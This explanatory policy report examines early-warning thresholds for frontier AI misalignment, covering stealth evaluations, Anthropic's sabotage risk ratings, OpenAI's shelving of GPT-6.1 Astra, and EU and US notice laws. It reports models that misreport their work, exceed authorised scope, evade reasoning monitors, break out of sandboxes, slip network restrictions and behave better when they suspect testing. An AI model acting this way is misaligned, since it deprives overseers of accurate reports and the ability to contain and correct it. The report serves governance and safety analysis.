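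Situational awareness was the main obstacle for this model. Fifty failures on a challenge are reasonably strong evidence because they suggest a true success rate below about 6 per cent with the same prompts and tools. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had reached neither level. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved again, but the company considered it too inconsistent to qualify, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

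Inconsistent performance is more reassuring in a test for misaligned behaviour than in a test for cyberattacks. A criminal using a model can try an attack 200 times and needs only one success. A model acting against its own developer may get caught the first time it fails, and the developer can then investigate every copy. If the model needs to go unnoticed five times and succeeds 42 per cent of the time, its chance of avoiding detection all five times is only about 1 per cent. But this protection depends on the developer noticing failures and responding to them.

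These tests give early warning only while models do poorly on them, and Google DeepMind already could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the new tier. Once a model passes, the developer knows that the model could deceive its overseers but not whether it would, so the developer also needs evidence about how the model behaves.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports combine evidence about abilities, behaviour and safeguards in a single verbal rating. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic then promised a similar report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, saying that it would then not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments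 of model capabilities" to comply with its policy.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk "very low", based partly on experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. It also drew on tests, which it took to show "limited context-dependent misalignment" but no dangerous, coherent goals. Anthropic kept the rating when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, but said the risk was higher than for previous models and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

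On 14 August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but thought these known behaviours were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It raised the rating partly because the incidents had made it less certain.

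The Mythos Preview assessment was a useful warning because Anthropic announced that the risk was rising before it changed the category. But Anthropic hasn't published probabilities for the categories. If "very low" ended at one in 10,000 and "low" at one in 100, a model could become almost 100 times as risky without changing category again. Readers also can't tell which rating would lead Anthropic to stop.

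The rating did not follow the sandbox results either. Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, yet in November Anthropic still rated the risk as low. That may be the right judgement, since the newer model was more capable and more likely to suspect it was being tested. A single behavioural rate therefore contributes little to the overall assessment.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

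In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's propensity for misaligned behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work.

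The regression seems to have come with an improvement users would want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. A model trained to push through obstacles may treat a permission limit as another one, and Jain described the balance as difficult. Commercial pressure could therefore bring the same problem back in later models.

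OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without finding that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. That makes the decision a stronger precedent for behavioural warnings than Anthropic's change of rating. OpenAI did not publish the rates or the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The bar also differed from a usual warning level because OpenAI applied it to a model that already existed, and failure blocked the release instead of starting preparations for a later danger.

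OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. If a model fails, the company has until the planned public release to correct it. A further check during training would give more time, though a half-trained model may not yet behave like the finished one.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This could take much less time than building a secure data centre, but it will be hard to know whether it has worked. If the company trains on situations that resemble its tests, a good score may show only that the model has learned to behave well in those situations. Good results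 on new tests, written by people who had not seen the training data, would be stronger evidence.

### What the distance could be

A warning level for misbehaviour has to be lower than the rate the developer considers unacceptable. If serious sabotage in one task in a million is unacceptable, the warning level should be, say, one in ten million. A level of one in 100,000 would be a mistake, because it is ten times the unacceptable rate. However, no test suite comes close to measuring a rate of one in ten million. If a model completes 1,800 scenarios without misbehaving, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about one in 600. They would need about three million clean results to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

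Rates are more useful for common, minor misbehaviour, and developers can use the growth of capability to calculate a margin. OpenAI sets a very high alignment standard for models with Critical cyber capabilities because the same unauthorised action could do more damage. If the possible harm from each incident doubles every four months, the acceptable rate has to halve every four months to keep the expected harm constant. A developer that can accept a rate of 0.8 per cent today would then need 0.1 per cent in a year. A model with a rate of 0.5 per cent would meet today's limit but prompt the developer to start work on meeting next year's.

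This calculation assumes that all incidents are equally serious, so a developer might measure distance by severity instead. Using a tool without permission could be a minor incident, hiding it from the user a more serious one, and disabling a safeguard the most serious. The warning would come when a model committed an incident of the second kind, before any model had committed one of the third. This works only if less serious misbehaviour appears first. Developers could check past models for that pattern, but a new model might misbehave only when the stakes were high enough to make it worthwhile, and would then have no recorded incidents before its first serious one.

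The distance to a dangerous threshold could also be measured by the strength of the evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model attempts serious sabotage in one high-stakes task in 10,000, and monitoring catches 99 per cent of the attempts. One task in a million then ends in undetected sabotage. If monitoring catches only 90 per cent, the figure rises to one in 100,000, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

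GPT-6 Astra shows why a developer would want a warning of this kind. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that pushed them to do so. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, but concluded that it needed ways to check alignment that did not rely on written reasoning alone. The ability to evade monitoring was a step towards the danger described in Google DeepMind's Level 2. Tracking how often models broke restrictions would not have revealed it, because that rate had improved.

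OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treated full safety cases, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use and again before releasing it to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also measures "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

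A developer could turn a safety case into a warning level by listing the arguments the case relies on, such as the model's lack of stealth, its good behaviour in use and the strength of the monitoring. If the case would still hold without one of them, losing one argument would be a warning and losing two would be the threshold. This would be less precise than a measured rate, and the arguments might fail together, since a model good enough at stealth could weaken all three. But it would alert the developer to problems that don't change the rate.

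### Whether one clear instance is enough

The simplest rule is to treat any clear instance of serious misalignment as a warning. One instance shows that the model has both the ability and the propensity to act that way under some conditions, which no capability test can show. The developer may be running many copies of the model at once, so even a rare behaviour will recur. At one incident per 100,000 tasks, a model that performs ten million tasks a day will cause 100 incidents daily. If models behave better when they suspect a test, each instance that testers see may represent many more that they miss.

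One objection is that the rule would put almost every current model on permanent alert, so the warning wouldn't help developers decide when to do something new. Gemini models misbehave in a few per cent of simulated scenarios, and even the best Claude result in the weakened sandbox corresponds to breakouts in more than 50 scenarios. Most of those scenarios left the model no other way to finish the task, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would break out in ordinary work.

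The rule would also penalise careful testing. If a model misbehaves in one scenario in 1,000, a developer that runs 100 scenarios has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this, while one that runs 1,800 has an 83 per cent chance. The second developer would be more likely to receive the warning, and perhaps the delay, because it had tested more. Companies would have a reason to test less or to define a "clear instance" narrowly.

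These objections are strong against pausing after every instance in a simulation, weaker against investigating each one, and weaker still for incidents outside a test. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to be offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and using a chatbot is far from a catastrophe, but a single real incident had shown that both the model's training and its containment had failed.

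Concealment deserves a stronger response than other misbehaviour of similar severity. If a model exceeds its permissions but reports this accurately, the developer can count the incidents and check whether a correction works. If the model hides them, the developer loses some of the evidence needed to judge the rest of the model's behaviour.

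## Laws that require notice before a threshold is reached

A company that sets its own warning level can raise it later, and may not have to tell anyone when a model reaches it. A law can require the company to notify a regulator before a model reaches the threshold. The European Union has such a law, while American states mostly require reports on a schedule or after something has gone wrong.

### The two-week notice in the EU AI Act

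The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers).

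The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after its model passes the computing threshold or after it "becomes known" that the model will pass it, whichever is earlier. The second condition makes this an early-warning duty, because a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains the legislators' reasoning that large runs take considerable planning and companies allocate the computing in advance.

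Providers should therefore estimate the total before the main training run begins, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One method uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

The other method, for many language models, is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) by the number of training tokens, then by six. Either estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent.

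Providers have to include later fine-tuning and any private training data they generated with AI, even samples they threw away. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a smaller one.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a company settles its plan for a training run on 1 March. The run will use 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the company expects to achieve 40 per cent of that. The run would therefore use about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the EU threshold.

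| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company knows that the run will pass 10^25, and the two weeks begin |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | Training starts |
| 30 April | The run passes 10^25 |
| 30 May | Training ends |

The Commission hears about the model more than six weeks before it passes the line and 11 weeks before training ends.

If the company had planned only 25 days of training, its estimate would have been 8.5 × 10^24, and it would not have had to notify anyone. It would still have had to keep track of how much computing it used, because the European Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model. If it decided in August to add ten days of reinforcement learning on the same chips, the total would rise to 1.2 × 10^25, and it would have two weeks from that decision to give notice.

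The permitted error of 30 per cent also means that the true figure could be above the threshold when the estimate is below it. For example, an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure of 1.1 × 10^25. To guard against this, a company could notify the Commission of any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, but the guidelines do not call for this buffer.

The Commission normally learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model may be able to do, because the notice contains little beyond the estimate and the method behind it. Only a provider that disputes the classification is expected to add what it knows about the model's abilities, including forecast benchmark scores. To win the dispute, the provider has to show that the model is not among the most advanced or otherwise poses no systemic risk, and it can't rely on safeguards it has built or plans to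 build. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

### The safety margin in the EU code of practice

More information about capabilities comes through a code of practice, published in July 2025, that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

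Signatories must write a safety framework and divide each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also account for propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so there is always a next threshold to prepare for.

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

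- the sources of risk, for example if the model improves after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to bring out everything the model could do
- the safeguards, for example if users find a way round them

The first two correspond to growth between tests and the elicitation gap, both in the formula for the warning level. The third is not in the formula, which assumes that safeguards work once they are ready. But the list leaves out lead time. The code also sets no minimum margin, so one company could allow for twofold growth and another for twentyfold, and both could call their margins appropriate.

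The code still improves on most company policies, because it requires signatories to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. In the worked example, a company that gave notice on 15 March would have to confirm its framework by 12 April, before the run passed 10^25.

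Signatories also have to run quick tests at "trigger points" during a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development. This restores something like the testing intervals that Anthropic and Google DeepMind dropped, except that each company chooses its own and explains them.

### Estimates of when the next tier will come

The code addresses lead time by requiring forecasts. For each risk that has tiers, the framework must estimate when the company can "reasonably foresee" having a model in a higher tier than any it has built so far. The estimates can be ranges or probabilities, and companies may draw on joint forecasts with other developers. Companies must explain their assumptions and how uncertain the estimates are. METR's (2025) template for companies that want to follow the code includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

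Suppose a signatory tells the AI Office that its models have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the next cyber tier within six months and a 50 per cent chance within a year. The safeguards for that tier take nine months to build. Even if work starts today, the chance that the models will reach the tier before the safeguards are ready is between 10 and 50 per cent. The AI Office could reasonably ask why work had not already begun.

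The code also requires signatories to act on the forecast. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, the signatory must take measures to keep them acceptable before continuing. This is a legal buffer, since the duty begins while the risk is still acceptable. However, the code does not define "soon", and a company that read it as one month would start far too late on measures that take a long time to build.

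### Who has signed, and what the Commission has enforced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. It must still notify the Commission about large models and comply with the Act in some other way, but it has not promised to forecast when its models will reach the next tier.

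The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. The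 Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test the models.

Mondaq lists security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release as safety topics, but not late notices or poor forecasts. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he was responding to incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

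Enforcement has since focused on those incidents. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

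### Whether the EU rules cover a model in testing

The incidents also raised doubts about when the Act begins to apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* in The New Indian Express. The Commission rejects this and says it can act from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market.

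A Commission official described a narrower scope for the rules in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply them during testing, but they would take effect if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That answer is hard to reconcile with advance notice. Article 52 can require a company to report a model before training ends, and the guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that it owes no notice until it decides to release a model in the EU.

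The same argument could apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff. The European Commission's *General FAQ* closes part of this gap by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes most of a company's commercial software might meet this test, but one that only does research might not. The remaining gap is serious for warnings about automated AI research because the danger may come from internal use.

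### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The chips in the worked case would need almost ten months to reach that figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, including for models they use only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework.

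The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take above the compute line. But the developer does not have to tell California that the run is coming, or that it expects a model to reach one of its capability thresholds. The closest thing to an early warning is a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Large developers send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A summary could reveal a growing danger before a model reaches any threshold, but its due date doesn't depend on how close the danger is.

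California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but gives them only 72 hours to report. Both states require these reports only after an incident has occurred.

An earlier federal rule came closer to the European one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned as well as current training above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the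 department had adopted a final rule.

| Rule | What starts the duty | What the developer provides | Notice in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52 | Knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations | An estimate of training compute | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Adopting a safety framework | Estimated time to the next risk tier | Yes, from signatories |
| California, regular summary | The calendar | Assessments of risk from internal use | Only if the assessments reveal a growing danger |
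| California and New York, incident reports | An incident | A description of what happened | No |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Planning or carrying out training above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and test results | Yes |

California's law could still make a voluntary buffer enforceable. If a company published a deadline for testing, as Anthropic did in 2023, missing it might count as a violation. But this gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development. Such wording is hard to violate because it doesn't commit the company to act. The paper also describes it as legally unclear what would count as a violation.

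### What a count of operations can warn about

Compute is attractive to regulators because a company has to obtain chips and electricity before it can train a large model, and inspectors can check its plans and invoices. But Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", so they would use it only as a first filter.

The compute threshold becomes a less reliable warning of danger over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a capability that needed 10^25 operations that year would need only about 10^24 two years later. A developer could then match the most advanced models of 2024 without giving notice. It could also train a small model to reproduce the skills of a much larger one, since the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the small model's total.

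The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone first has to notice what the model can do, so the regulator loses the advance warning.

Leading developers have the opposite problem. They pass 10^25 with almost every major model, so the notice doesn't distinguish a minor upgrade from a model about to reach a dangerous threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only five to 15 companies would have to follow it. The experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add measures of capability. A higher compute threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small, efficient models, so adding measures of capability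 makes more sense.

Even a good notice helps only if the regulator can use the time. Eleven weeks may be enough to find outside evaluators and prepare tests, but not to strengthen hospitals' computer systems. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and critics of its enforcement consider that far too few. Knowing about a model also does not guarantee access to it, since the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export controls. The experts behind the code complained in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments, and proposed a dedicated foresight unit.

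### Duties based on what a company foresees

A forecast of capability relates more directly to the danger than a count of operations does, but it is much harder for a regulator to check. A company that orders enough chips for 2 × 10^25 operations can hardly claim that it did not expect to pass 10^25, but its purchase records don't show when it expected a model to help an amateur make a weapon. Informed people badly underestimated progress in 2026, so a wrong forecast may have been an honest mistake.

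Such a duty may also give companies a reason not to make estimates. If notice is due only when something "becomes known", a company that makes no estimate has nothing to report. The European Commission addresses this for compute by expecting every provider near the threshold to estimate its compute before training. Its guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. The code avoids the problem more directly by requiring a forecast in every framework, even if the company thinks the next tier is years away.

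Companies still have an incentive to forecast a late date. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, and the same pressure applies to timelines. Virkkunen added to that pressure by arguing that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her view is sensible for a model that lacks adequate safeguards, but if companies expect a frank warning to prevent a release, they will have a reason to give fewer frank warnings.

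The word "reasonably" in the code gives the AI Office some protection, because a company would have to show that its forecast was consistent with what it had good grounds to expect. Investigators could compare the forecast with the company's internal plans, its statements to investors and other developers' estimates. Anthropic's prospectus of November 2026, for example, contained a stronger conclusion about automated research than the company's system card from the day before.

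Over time, the AI Office could also compare each company's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a company forecasts a 10 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within a year for each of ten risks, and then reaches it for five of them. If the forecasts were honest and the outcomes independent, this would happen about once in 600 times. One unexpected advance could move a model up a tier on several risks at once, which would make the evidence weaker, but it would still justify asking the company for larger safety margins.

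Forecasts need regular updates to work as warnings. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and review them at least once a year after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate. If capability doubles every four months, the latest models are eight times as capable as those behind a year-old forecast. Updating forecasts every three months, as California requires for risk summaries, would cut that factor to 1.7, and a missed date would be easy to prove.
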